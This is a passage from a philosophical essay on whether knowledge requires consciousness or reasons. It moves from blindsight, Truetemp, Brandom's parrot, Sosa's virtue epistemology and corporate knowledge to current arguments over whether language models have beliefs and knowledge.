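The contrast with running water is sound, but one can draw it without mentioning consciousness. A frog's signal can be wrong because it has a function, whereas water cannot be wrong about where the bottom is. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle relies on consciousness only because he can't think of anything else that would make the difference. That is a little unfair, because he also argues from aspectual shape. The function of the frog's signal doesn't settle whether it means food or something small, dark and moving, and Searle could say that we should expect this of a state with no aspectual shape.

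The claim that neurons never amount to an aspectual shape is harder to accept. Searle grants that a perfect science of the brain might let us tell from a scan that a man wanted water and not H2O. He objects that we would still be inferring this, because the description of the neurons would not mention water. But a description of molecules does not mention wetness either, and the molecules still determine whether something is wet. The need for an inference therefore does not show that the neurons fail to determine what the man wants.

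González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, argues that Searle's unconscious mental states are not mental. If a sleeping person has only neurons that could cause a conscious thought, we can describe those neurons without adding that the person is in a mental state. Adding it would be like calling a seed an unconscious tree because it can grow into one. Searle answers that we often describe things by what they can cause, as when we call a chemical a poison. They therefore disagree about whether the ability to cause a conscious thought is enough to make something a belief, as the ability to poison someone is enough to make a chemical a poison.

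"Could be conscious" is also hard to define. Searle imagines people who have the brain state that makes everyone else aware of wanting water, but who can never become aware of wanting it. He says that they do want water, because something is merely blocking their awareness. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that would make people aware of the rules of grammar they follow. If the possibility of such a pill is enough, the connection principle allows the rules that Searle wanted to exclude. If it isn't, he needs to explain why the blocked desire counts and the rules don't.

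Ned Block objected that there could surely be a zombie with beliefs. Searle replied that nothing would settle whether the zombie's word "rabbit" meant rabbits or stages in the lives of rabbits. He takes this puzzle from W. V. O. Quine, who thought the same was true of people. Searle thinks consciousness makes our meanings definite, but he doesn't explain how, and a vivid image of a rabbit is also an image of a stage in a rabbit's life.

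The connection principle is therefore not a secure basis for denying that a machine could know things. Even if it were true, it would allow some unconscious perception in people. Searle treats blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see, as another case where awareness is blocked.

### What people with blindsight can do

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the main area of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a man known as DB by flashing lights in his blind area. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements corresponded only weakly to where the lights were, but he could reach towards them quite accurately. He could also tell an X from an O well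 above chance. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Weiskrantz later added "commentary keys", which the patient pressed after each forced guess to report whether he had seen anything.

*Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes a similar test of a patient, SL. A pattern of bars moved up or down in her blind area, and she had to choose a direction and say whether she had seen it or guessed. On the 90% of trials where she said she had guessed, she was right 55.28% of the time, significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance (p < 0.05). She also did better than chance when guessing about orientation, colour and contrast. On the 32 trials where she said she had seen the motion, she was right 58% of the time, but that is too few trials to rule out luck.

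Her score of fifty-five per cent is evidence that her brain was processing the motion, but it is far from reliable. A person who is wrong nearly half the time does not know the answers under any of the theories discussed so far, whether or not she feels anything. Other patients do much better on some tasks. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* reports that a person with blindsight may walk round obstacles in a room without being prompted to guess.

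Researchers disagree about whether people with blindsight see nothing. A choice between "seen" and "guessed" gives a patient no way to report a faint impression. *Seeing without Seeing?* describes a scale with four answers: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Healthy volunteers had found that this scale described their experience better. When researchers used it with a blindsight patient, GR, her answers suggested that she had degraded conscious vision. When SL used a graded scale, she did no better than chance at judging orientation when she reported no awareness. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* found that another patient's accuracy and awareness rose and fell together, and attributes earlier contrary findings to the way researchers question patients.

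There is also evidence on the other side. *The nature of blindsight*, a review, points out that patients who perform equally well in their blind and sighted areas still report awareness only in the sighted one. It also describes a test in which a patient, GY, had to give the opposite of the right answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. GY could do the ordinary task without awareness, but performed at chance on the reversed version. This suggests that he could not use the information freely even when it was good enough for a correct guess.

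### Smithies's argument

Declan Smithies holds that perception justifies beliefs only if it is phenomenally conscious. Since he thinks that knowledge requires justification, it follows that a being without experience knows nothing. He set out the view in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), and Smithies, in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, summarises his case from perception. He accepts that blindsight patients can come to know things indirectly. A patient who learns that her guesses are usually right can infer that her next guess probably is. He denies that she can know directly, as other people know that the lights are on just by looking. Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, lays out the argument roughly as follows:

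1. Blindsight patients don't form beliefs directly about what is in the blind area. They withhold belief.
2. This does not make them any less than fully rational.
3. If their unconscious visual information justified such beliefs directly, withholding them would be less than fully rational.
4. So the information does not justify such beliefs directly.

Miyazono mainly objects to how Smithies moves between real and imaginary patients. Real patients probably believe that they can't see anything in the blind area. That belief could explain why they withhold judgment about what is there, and it could also cancel a justification that the visual information would otherwise provide. Smithies avoids this problem by imagining patients who lack the belief. But then real patients are no longer evidence of what the imaginary ones would do, since people who didn't think they were blind there might simply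 form beliefs based on the visual information. Miyazono also doubts that a patient is fully rational just because the damage affected her sight and not her thinking.

Eric Thomson, commenting on Smithies's post, objects to the claim that the patients would be less than rational. He suggests that a scientist who has measured a patient's accuracy can know that the patient's belief is justified even though the patient doesn't. Smithies compares the patient to a juror who has strong evidence that the defendant is innocent but refuses to believe it. The comparison seems wrong, because the juror has heard the evidence and the patient doesn't know she has any.

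Smithies has a better reply. On Thomson's view, a patient could be justified in believing "There's an X there, but I have no justification for believing it", which sounds irrational. Thomson would have the patient say only that she doesn't know whether she is justified. Smithies thinks this is irrational too, and that anyone unsure whether a belief is justified should give it up. This rule is strict, because many people would have to give up most of the dates they learned at school.

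Even if the argument works, it shows only that blindsight patients lack something that justifies belief. The missing thing might not be experience, since these patients also don't form beliefs about the blind area, and GY couldn't use the information freely. To isolate experience, Smithies imagines a patient with "super-blindsight", who spontaneously and reliably forms true beliefs about the blind area but has no experience of it.

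| Case | Experience | Belief | Free use | Direct knowledge, for Smithies? | For a simple reliabilist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blindsight | None or faint | No | Little | No | No |
| Super-blindsight | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Reliabilism and Smithies's view disagree only about super-blindsight, which nobody has. A reliabilist can say that real blindsight patients don't know because they don't form beliefs or aren't accurate enough. Smithies says that a super-blindsighted patient would be irrational to trust beliefs that came to her with no apparent source. This is plausible at first but less so after years in which the beliefs have always been right, though by then Smithies can say that she knows by inference from her record of accuracy.

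Smithies also argues that experience in particular justifies belief. When Mika looks at a castle, she can tell by reflection that there seems to be a castle in front of her, and so that she has some justification for believing there is one. Unconscious information gives her no such sign that it is present. Jessie Munton replied that a very simple feeling, without the richness of ordinary seeing, could serve just as well if it always accompanied the accurate beliefs. Smithies answers that a feeling of confidence itself needs justification, whereas a perceptual experience doesn't. Munton's point is still a problem for him, because his explanation requires only a sign that the person can notice, and a person could in principle have access to a sign without feeling it.

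Byrne, in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, points out that a follower of Williamson could agree with Smithies that justification depends only on mental states, since Williamson counts knowing as one. Smithies's distinctive claim is that *felt* states provide the justification. This implies that zombies, if they are possible, would know nothing, however well they navigated their surroundings. Smithies accepts this implication.

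### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Smithies also imagines a surgeon who secretly implants a device that lets a patient correctly guess how many fingers someone is holding up behind his head. Philosophers have long used examples like this to object to reliabilism. The people in them are ordinary conscious people who get things right without knowing why.

In 1980, Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or impossible, or that he has the power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour says that Norman doesn't know this, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that he is right. Norman also believes, on good but inconclusive ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour argues that if Norman had to bet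 a large sum on one of the two beliefs, it would be more reasonable to bet on the one about the Attorney General.

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer describes Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has put a tiny thermometer in his head without telling him. The device makes him think, correctly, that the temperature is 104 degrees. He has many such thoughts, wonders slightly why he is so interested in the temperature, and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information about the temperature but doesn't know what it is.

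Truetemp is close to a literal case of the theory that David Armstrong had proposed in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). Armstrong compared beliefs that do not rest on inference to thermometer readings. A false belief is like a wrong reading, and a belief that is true by luck is like a broken thermometer that happens to show the right temperature. Knowledge is like the reading of a good thermometer, which has to be right given how the instrument works. More exactly, a's true belief that c is J is knowledge if a has some property H such that it is a law of nature that

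∀x ∀y [(x has H and x believes that y is J) → y is J]

For Truetemp, H includes having the working implant. An ordinary thermometer does not meet this condition because it has no beliefs. Armstrong can therefore deny, without appealing to experience or reasons, that the thermostat knows the room is cold. But he has to explain what beliefs are and why the thermostat has none.

Truetemp also meets the combined standard of information, use and function. His internal state varies reliably with the temperature and affects what he says, and the surgeon installed the device for that purpose. Someone who agrees with Lehrer that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature must therefore add a further condition for knowledge.

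Alvin Goldman answered in 1986 by adding that the believer must have no good reason to distrust the process. He thought Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would surely have come across some evidence of it. The same reasoning applies to Truetemp, who knows that people can't usually tell the exact temperature without an instrument. On Goldman's account, a child can know that there is a cup on the table, since she has no reason to distrust her eyes. The account also explains why we would change our minds about Truetemp if everyone were born with a thermometer in the head and relied on it from infancy.

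Our reactions to Truetemp may be unreliable. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing just after reading about someone who clearly had it. A theory therefore shouldn't depend heavily on our verdict on this one case, though the finding doesn't show that Lehrer is wrong.

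The Truetemp case also shows that Smithies and Lehrer have different requirements. Suppose the implant gave Truetemp a distinct feeling for each temperature. This might satisfy Smithies, because the temperature would then be part of Truetemp's perceptual experience. Lehrer would still require him to have some reason to think these feelings are accurate.

### The parrot that says "red"

Someone could teach a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and it might become as reliable as a three-year-old. Robert Brandom says that the child is taking part in a game of giving and asking for reasons, while the parrot is only making a noise. He does not think the difference is a feeling of redness, which the parrot may well have. When the child says that a ball is red, she commits herself to its having a colour and rules out its being green, and she may take back what she said if someone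 tells her that there is a red lamp above it. The parrot's "red" has no such connections with anything else.

Brandom was developing an idea from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars held that calling a state knowledge places it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than merely describing it. On his view, a woman's report that a tie is green expresses knowledge only if she is reliable about green things and knows that she is. This seems to create a regress, since she could learn that she is reliable only from earlier observations. Sellars replied that she can now use her memories of those occasions as evidence, even though her reports were not yet knowledge when she made them.

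Brandom himself requires less. He describes an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking, but cannot say how she does it and doesn't trust her first impressions until she has checked them with a microscope. Her colleagues have seen how often she is right, so they credit her with knowledge before she checks. Brandom agrees with them because she understands what it means for a pot to be Toltec and can reason about it. In his view, someone can know particular things through reliability alone, but not everything a person knows could be known that way.

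This explains well why the parrot doesn't know that the ball is *red*. It also fits the earlier suggestion that a knower must be able to combine one fact with others, which the thermostat cannot do. But combining facts and defending them in conversation are different abilities. A dog that sees its owner move the food to another cupboard goes to the new one, and if that cupboard is locked, it may fetch the owner. It uses what it has learned in more than one way, though it can't give reasons. A follower of Sellars can say that the dog knows where the food is only in a loose sense of "know". Most people would find that harder to believe than the claim that knowing doesn't require giving reasons.

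The ability to give reasons can also mislead. Searle describes a man who is ordered under hypnosis to crawl about on the floor. Later, fully awake, he starts to crawl and explains that he thinks he has dropped his watch. That would be a sensible reason to crawl, but it isn't why he is crawling. Anyone who tests for knowledge by asking for reasons therefore needs evidence beyond the answer itself that the belief rests on those reasons.

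### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa offers a compromise in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), where he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skillful shot can hit the target without hitting it *because of* the skill, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it succeeds because of skill, and a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He counts apt belief as animal knowledge, which both the dog and the child who sees the cup have.

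Reflective knowledge requires the person also to have an apt belief that her first belief is apt. If K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge, the relation is roughly

K⁺p ↔ KKp

On this view, Truetemp may have animal knowledge of the temperature, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he has no idea how he gets it right. So Sosa can agree with Armstrong that Truetemp knows something, and with Lehrer that he falls short of what an ordinary adult achieves. People who disagree about such a case may be using "know" for different achievements.

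Hilary Kornblith objects that reflection is just another psychological process, and often an unreliable one, since people who examine their own beliefs tend to find good reasons for what they already think. The formula also seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose the surgeon adds a second implant that reliably makes Truetemp believe that his thoughts about the temperature come from a competent source. Truetemp would then have an apt belief about his apt belief and still have no idea why he is right. Sosa wants the beliefs to form a coherent view of how one knows, which would exclude this case. But that is close to requiring reasons again, at least for the higher kind of knowledge.

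The division is still useful because it lets us ask what each kind is good for. A traveller who wants to know the temperature can rely on Truetemp. But if Truetemp has a head injury, someone deciding whether to keep relying on him would do better with a person who understands where the answers come from.

### What a company knows

Dogs presumably have experiences but don't give reasons. A company can state its reasons in a letter and produce the documents behind them, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences beyond those of its staff.

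People often say that companies know things, and courts sometimes agree. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of them. An appeals court approved the instruction, partly because companies could otherwise escape responsibility by dividing information among their staff. That is a good reason to hold the bank responsible, but it may only show that the bank ought to have known. If the three employees never spoke to one another, the bank could not have acted on the complete rules. The same problem arose with the two temperature sensors whose readings together established that a room was between 18 and 20 degrees.

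Alexander Bird (2010) describes a scientist, Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a journal. Years later he is dead, and the few people who read his article have died or forgotten it. Then another researcher, Professor O., finds it through an index and uses it. Bird argues that the scientific community knew about the discovery all along, because the journal and the index kept it available to whoever needed it. Jennifer Lackey objects that during the forgotten years the discovery could not have guided anything the community did or said, and that a colleague who asked every living expert would not have learned of it.

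Lackey seems right about the years when nobody was looking. The article was then much like the chart on the seabed, though far easier to recover. Ordinary companies are a stronger case. A delivery company has a customer's address in its files, its drivers go there, its staff can give the address on request, and correcting it in one place changes what all of them do. Yet perhaps nobody at the company has the address in mind. Smithies could say that this "knowledge" is shorthand for what employees come to know when they look at a screen. That explanation works less well if software chooses the route and prints the label before anyone looks.

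If the dog knows where its food is and the company knows where its customer lives, then knowing does not in general require experience or the ability to give reasons. The dog and the company both have information that is available for many uses.

### A workspace inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for this sort of availability inside a language model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They started from global workspace theory, an influential theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, where many of these processors can read it. The workspace holds only a little information at a time.

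Their method looks for internal states that the model is ready to put into words. At each layer, the model represents each token by a list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in this list would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in h at the final layer ÷ change in h at this layer)

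Each layer has its own J, which is a table of numbers. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's last step for choosing words gives a ranking of the words that h generally tends to make the model output. The averaging separates what the model is disposed to output from what it is about to output. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the rankings, though neither was in the request or the reply.

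Gurnee and colleagues found representations that the model could report, then tested whether these representations had four other features of conscious access in people. They conclude that the model can bring up the representations when instructed, reasons with them, and can use the same one in many different ways, and that the representations make up only a small part of its internal processing. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is better evidence than a correlation would be, because it shows that the reasoning depends on these representations.

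The comparison with the brain is incomplete. The brain's workspace sends information back to the processors through loops, but the researchers found their effect within a single pass through the model's layers, which contains no loops. They found some competition for entry to the workspace but cannot say whether it resembles the sudden "ignition" that neuroscientists describe. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings for roughly the first third of the layers make little sense.

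The finding concerns access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their experiments don't test for them, so a zombie would pass the same tests. For Smithies, then, the finding leaves open whether the model could be justified in believing anything. If knowledge depends instead on being able to use information freely, the model's workspace is a better candidate for knowledge than GY's blind area, where the information could produce a correct guess but not the opposite answer. But a false statement can enter a workspace as easily as a true one. If a model had learned from its training text that Koraku-en was in Hiroshima, "Hiroshima" could be just as available for report and reasoning as "Okayama" is now.

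## Arguments for and against knowledge in language models

Anyone who claims a language model knows where Koraku-en is has to explain how it could believe anything. One answer is that a thing has beliefs if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it does. Philosophers call this interpretationism, and an early version was about thermostats.

### Explaining a machine by its beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1979 that a thermostat can have beliefs. He credited it with only three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He did not credit it with the belief that it has beliefs. McCarthy thought it was legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so is useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.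 It is not much use for a thermostat, since anyone can learn how the switch works.

Daniel Dennett turned this idea into a theory of what beliefs are. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program. In practice, it works better to assume that the computer wants to win and sees that its queen is in danger, and then work out which move would make sense. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in detail this way has beliefs, and that there is no further question about whether it *really* has them.

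Language models seem to suit the intentional stance. If a model has said that Koraku-en is in Okayama, a user can predict that it will suggest hotels in Okayama and trains that stop there. Nobody could predict this by working through the model's billions of weights by hand. A sceptic therefore needs another explanation that predicts the same behaviour about as well.

One popular view is that language models are like libraries. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, call the models "cultural technologies", which pass on what people have already thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and test it by asking how a model's words get their meaning.

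### Names that no text contained

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of her page also refers to him, even if the copy was made by accident, because it comes from what she wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. If models have no beliefs or intentions, all the meaning in their output must be derivative.

Lederman and Mahowald use a simple program to show how this could be possible even though models write sentences nobody has written before. The program replaces each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it still means something, because the program took its words from people and reliably kept the grammar of the original. A program that drew every word separately at random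 might also print the sentence about Shakespeare, but they think its output would not mean anything as a whole, any more than sand dunes blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence would.

New names are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose a user asks a model to write four short poems and make up a name for each, and the model calls the third one "Velmira". Later the user asks which poem mentions rain, and the model correctly answers "Velmira". No training text used that word for that poem, so the name can't get its reference from an earlier use. An easy explanation is that the model meant to name the poem and believes that Velmira is the one about rain.

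Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true. To see how this works, imagine a philosopher who gives it a 30% chance. She thinks that if it is true, the naming cases raise the probability that models have beliefs from 0.4 to 0.7, and that if it is false they make no difference. Her overall confidence should then rise by

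0.3 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.09

The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument can move someone who doubts interpretationism, though perhaps not very far.

A defender of the library view could point out that a phone also generates new names. It might label a new photograph "IMG_2041", and nobody concludes that it has beliefs. The label refers to the photograph because engineers set up a naming scheme. Perhaps "Velmira" refers to the poem because the model copied the human practice of naming things from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald think such additions complicate the view so much that there is little reason left to hold it. The difference in how the phone and the model can use their names also seems more important than the novelty of the name. The phone can only use its label to find the file, while the model can use "Velmira" to compare the poem with the others or to suggest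 changes.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

One objection to interpretationism is that behaviour does not distinguish finely enough between mental states. When a model answers "Okayama", we could explain the answer in at least three ways:

- It believes that the garden is in Okayama.
- It believes that people generally say the garden is in Okayama.
- It believes that "Okayama" is the answer its trainers would have rewarded.

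Only the first is a belief about where the garden is, but all three lead to the same answer. We can partly separate them by asking about popular mistakes. A model that denies that people use only a tenth of their brains is not just repeating what is most often said. But it might be repeating what experts say, or what careful trainers would have rewarded, and these nearly always agree with the best available evidence.

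Dennett could reply that we should look at more behaviour, including what the model would do in unusual situations, and that if two explanations fit all of it equally well, there is no fact about which is right. This is plausible for some fine distinctions but less plausible as a general rule, because Block's look-up machine could match a person's conversation without having anything like the person's beliefs. If a system's inner workings matter in that case, they could also matter here.

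Interpretationism also leaves open what turns a belief into knowledge. The model that learned about Okayama Castle from a novelist's inventions that happened to be true seems not to know about the castle, yet ascribing beliefs to it would explain its answers just as well. The poem is a better case for knowledge because the text of "Velmira" is part of the conversation the model is processing, and its answer would change if the rain were in a different poem. If the model has beliefs at all, it is hard to see what more it would need to know the answer, unless knowing requires consciousness or something else that no ordinary conversation would reveal.

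### Starting from the fact that models answer questions

Some philosophers think we can reach the same conclusion without a theory of belief. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT understanding and answering a question about the capital of France. They add general connections between such activities and states of mind, for example that answering questions goes with knowing things, and knowing things goes with believing them. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions.

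One reply is that "answers" is a figure of speech here, as when people say that a cash machine asks for their PIN. Cappelen and Dever reject this because people who speak loosely usually correct themselves when pressed. Someone who says it is three o'clock will admit, if it matters, that it is two minutes to three. They don't think people similarly take back the claim that ChatGPT understood their question. But some users surely would if asked whether it *literally* understood, and others would not know what to say.

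The argument also depends on a closer connection between answering and knowing than there is. A quiz contestant who guesses "Okayama" has answered the question without knowing the answer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that someone who answers thousands of varied questions correctly must know many things. That is true of people, because nobody could guess so well, but the sceptic disputes whether it is true of a machine that learned from an enormous amount of text.

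Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about what does *not* count against a model. They criticise a version of the redescription fallacy, in which people describe how the technology works and then conclude that it is "just" autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that the sceptic assumes the conclusion if "everything the model does" leaves out understanding and answering questions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call the habit of saying "just" "Justaism" and ask those who do it to specify which capacity the models lack.

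*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the ordinary practice of ascribing mental states gives us some reason to credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, provided these states demand little metaphysically. Further evidence can defeat that reason. The paper is more cautious about phenomenal consciousness, which it regards as demanding much more.

Further evidence might show that a model's success is fragile. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three closed doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with no prize behind it. The contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. But if the doors are made of glass, she can see the prize when she first chooses, and switching would lose it. A solver who still recommends switching is repeating the famous answer without accounting for the change. *Large language models and scientific discourse*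 (2026) calls this "overshadowing": the established discussion of a problem dominates so strongly that models miss small changes that make the old answer nonsensical. It also reports that a panel of models and a panel of people gave starkly different responses to a newly invented Monty Hall prompt. It concludes that the intelligence is in the people and not in the models, though it expects models to match people on the new prompt soon.

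That expectation makes the result hard to use as a test. Improvement would support the paper's conclusion if it came only from people discussing the new prompt online, but a later model's success on variations that nobody has discussed would count against that conclusion. Millière and Buckner recommend new, carefully controlled questions for this reason. They add that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a failure doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

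### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge, whereas the positions so far mostly treat it as one thing that a model either has or lacks. A system has instrumental knowledge when it knows true propositions because of its abilities. Worldly knowledge also requires a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of real things, as a computer game's physics engine represents how objects fall and collide. A person with worldly knowledge uses her world model to grasp what a sentence is about.

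Yildirim and Paul suggest that a language model gets its instrumental knowledge by inferring the task from the text. On the internet, "TL;DR" usually comes before a summary, and paired sentences in two languages suggest a translation. To predict the next word well there, a network may need to recognise the task and use it to guide its prediction. Yildirim and Paul think translation shows how instrumental knowledge could exist with little or no worldly knowledge. A system might learn how words and paragraphs correspond across two languages without representing the physical world the texts describe.

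They illustrate the difference with a question about balancing objects, which they put to GPT-4 ten times in each of two wordings.

| Question to GPT-4 | Most frequent answer | Times out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball? | A ball on a box | 10 |
| Is it easier to balance a sphere on a cube or a cube on a sphere? | A cube on a sphere | 8 |

The first answer is right and the second is wrong, although both questions describe the same situation. Someone who imagined the objects would give the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were given its training text, a method that works better for common phrases than for rare ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a later model may well answer both correctly, but the example still illustrates the distinction.

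A language model might also have some worldly knowledge. Training compresses a vast amount of text into a much smaller number of weights, and one good way to compress descriptions of falling objects is to represent how objects fall. Yildirim and Paul admit that there are many other ways and that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models have learned this one. They expect models to have only as much worldly knowledge as their training tasks made worthwhile. Similarly, people imagine events in only as much detail as a task requires. A rough mental picture is enough to tell whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a more detailed simulation.

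Paul developed the account further on her own in January 2026. She describes instrumental knowledge as the reliable, successful use of an instrument for a defined task, and adds a matching notion of instrumental belief. A language model's instrument is next-word prediction. Her taxonomy runs from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, to language models, but excludes the thermostat. In this version, worldly knowledge depends on representations produced by the right causal contact with the world. This improves the account's treatment of the model that learned from the novelist. The model lacks worldly knowledge of the castle because the castle had no part in producing its internal representation, even though that representation might match the real castle perfectly.

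Requiring the "right" kind of causal contact with the world doesn't specify which kinds are right. A historian knows who won the Battle of Waterloo only from documents, and this still counts as knowledge of the world. A model also learns about the battle from documents, so if its causal contact is of the wrong kind, the reason must be something other than that it wasn't there.

### Testing the account

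Critics may say that instrumental knowledge stretches the word "know", though people already say that a phone knows where they are. GPT-4's answers about balancing raise a more serious difficulty. By Yildirim and Paul's definition, GPT-4 seems to have instrumental knowledge that balancing a ball on a box is easier, because it reliably gave that answer. Yet it usually said the opposite when the question was reworded, much like a model that names first Berlin and then Hamburg as the capital of Germany. One could reply that the definition also requires a wide range of abilities, including answering the reworded question. In that case GPT-4 didn't have the knowledge, and instrumental knowledge is harder to get than it first appears.

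The line between the worm and the thermostat is also difficult to draw. The worm is more flexible than an ordinary thermostat, which always responds to the same temperature in the same way. *C. elegans* tends to crawl towards the temperature at which it last found food and to avoid one at which it has starved. But some thermostats also adapt, learning when a household gets up and heating the rooms in advance. Dennett imagined adding more and more sensors and responses to a thermostat, and thought that no single addition would turn it into something that really represents its room.

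So flexibility seems to be a matter of degree. This is not a serious problem for the account, since baldness has no exact cutoff either, but we should expect some cases with no clear answer. Language models are not borderline cases on this measure, because they can use a fact in far more ways than a worm can.

Paul's notion of an instrument raises the harder question of what uses it. A hammer is an instrument because a carpenter uses it, so if next-word prediction is an instrument, something must use it too. The person typing the question uses it, but then the knowledge would seem to be hers. If the model is the user, we need to say what the model is apart from the network that does the predicting.

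One possible answer is that people use parts of themselves, such as their hands and memories. Pretraining gives the network the ability to predict text, and posttraining might give the whole system an aim, such as answering questions truthfully, for which it uses that ability. This makes sense if the trained system has aims. But a sceptic who denies that it has any will say that describing the system as "using" the ability assumes what Paul needed to show.

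### Maps, abacuses and traffic lights

Goddu and colleagues argue that language models are tools and, like other tools, have no knowledge. A map, they point out, doesn't know the way home, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, though people need knowledge to make and use them. On their view, language models perform our tasks, not tasks of their own, and their answers are true and relevant only "by our lights".

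Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental". Psychologists use it for what a rat learns when it finds that pressing a lever brings food. This is knowledge of what difference an action makes, and they deny that any amount of prediction could provide it. In their example, light from a traffic light outside appears on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, and then green again. An observer can soon predict the next colour without knowing what produces the lights or what would change them.

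The example works because two different causes can lead to the same predictions. Suppose the lights could come either from the traffic light or from a party lamp in the room:

| | If the cause is the traffic light | If the cause is the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(green next, given red now) | 1 | 1 |
| Pr(green next, given red now and someone unplugs the lamp) | 1 | 0 |

We can learn about the first row by watching the wall, but to learn about the second we have to unplug the lamp or have some other reason to expect a particular result.

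Goddu and colleagues say that crediting language models with knowledge takes three leaps of faith: that a model of a thing can become that thing, that detecting statistical patterns can lead to causal understanding, and that language models are agents.

The claim about models is the weakest. A computer model of a storm doesn't produce rain, but a computer model of someone doing arithmetic does arithmetic. Calling something a model doesn't settle whether it knows anything, because the dispute is over whether knowing is more like a storm or more like arithmetic. Serving human purposes doesn't rule out knowledge either, since a sheepdog, unlike a map, knows the way home even though people breed and train it for work.

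Their point about causes is stronger, but text, unlike the lights on the wall, includes reports of what happened when people unplugged lamps, stopped taking medicines or changed a line of code. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from such reports without doing an experiment. Goddu and colleagues can answer that readers already have the idea of making something happen, which children develop through their own and other people's actions. Without that idea, a reader would find only more patterns in the reports. The disagreement is then about whether the idea of a cause can come from text as well as from action.

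Yiu and colleagues compared models with children on tasks that required finding new uses for tools and working out new causal structures. They suggest that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to innovate as children do. We can't tell from their 2023 results how recent models would do, but the results make it clear that adding pictures to the training data isn't necessarily enough.

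Yildirim and Paul published a response in 2024 that defended looking for new ways to characterise and acquire knowledge. Their original article already partly answers the objections. They never claimed that successful prediction guarantees worldly knowledge, and they pointed to a small network, trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, whose internal states encoded the board and affected its choice of moves. They cautioned that the network learned from more than a million examples of play on 64 squares, and that no collection of text covers the world that thoroughly. The Othello result therefore makes it more plausible that a network trained on prediction can gain causal understanding, at least in a small domain, but it doesn't show that the network had aims of its own.

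### Models that state falsehoods fluently

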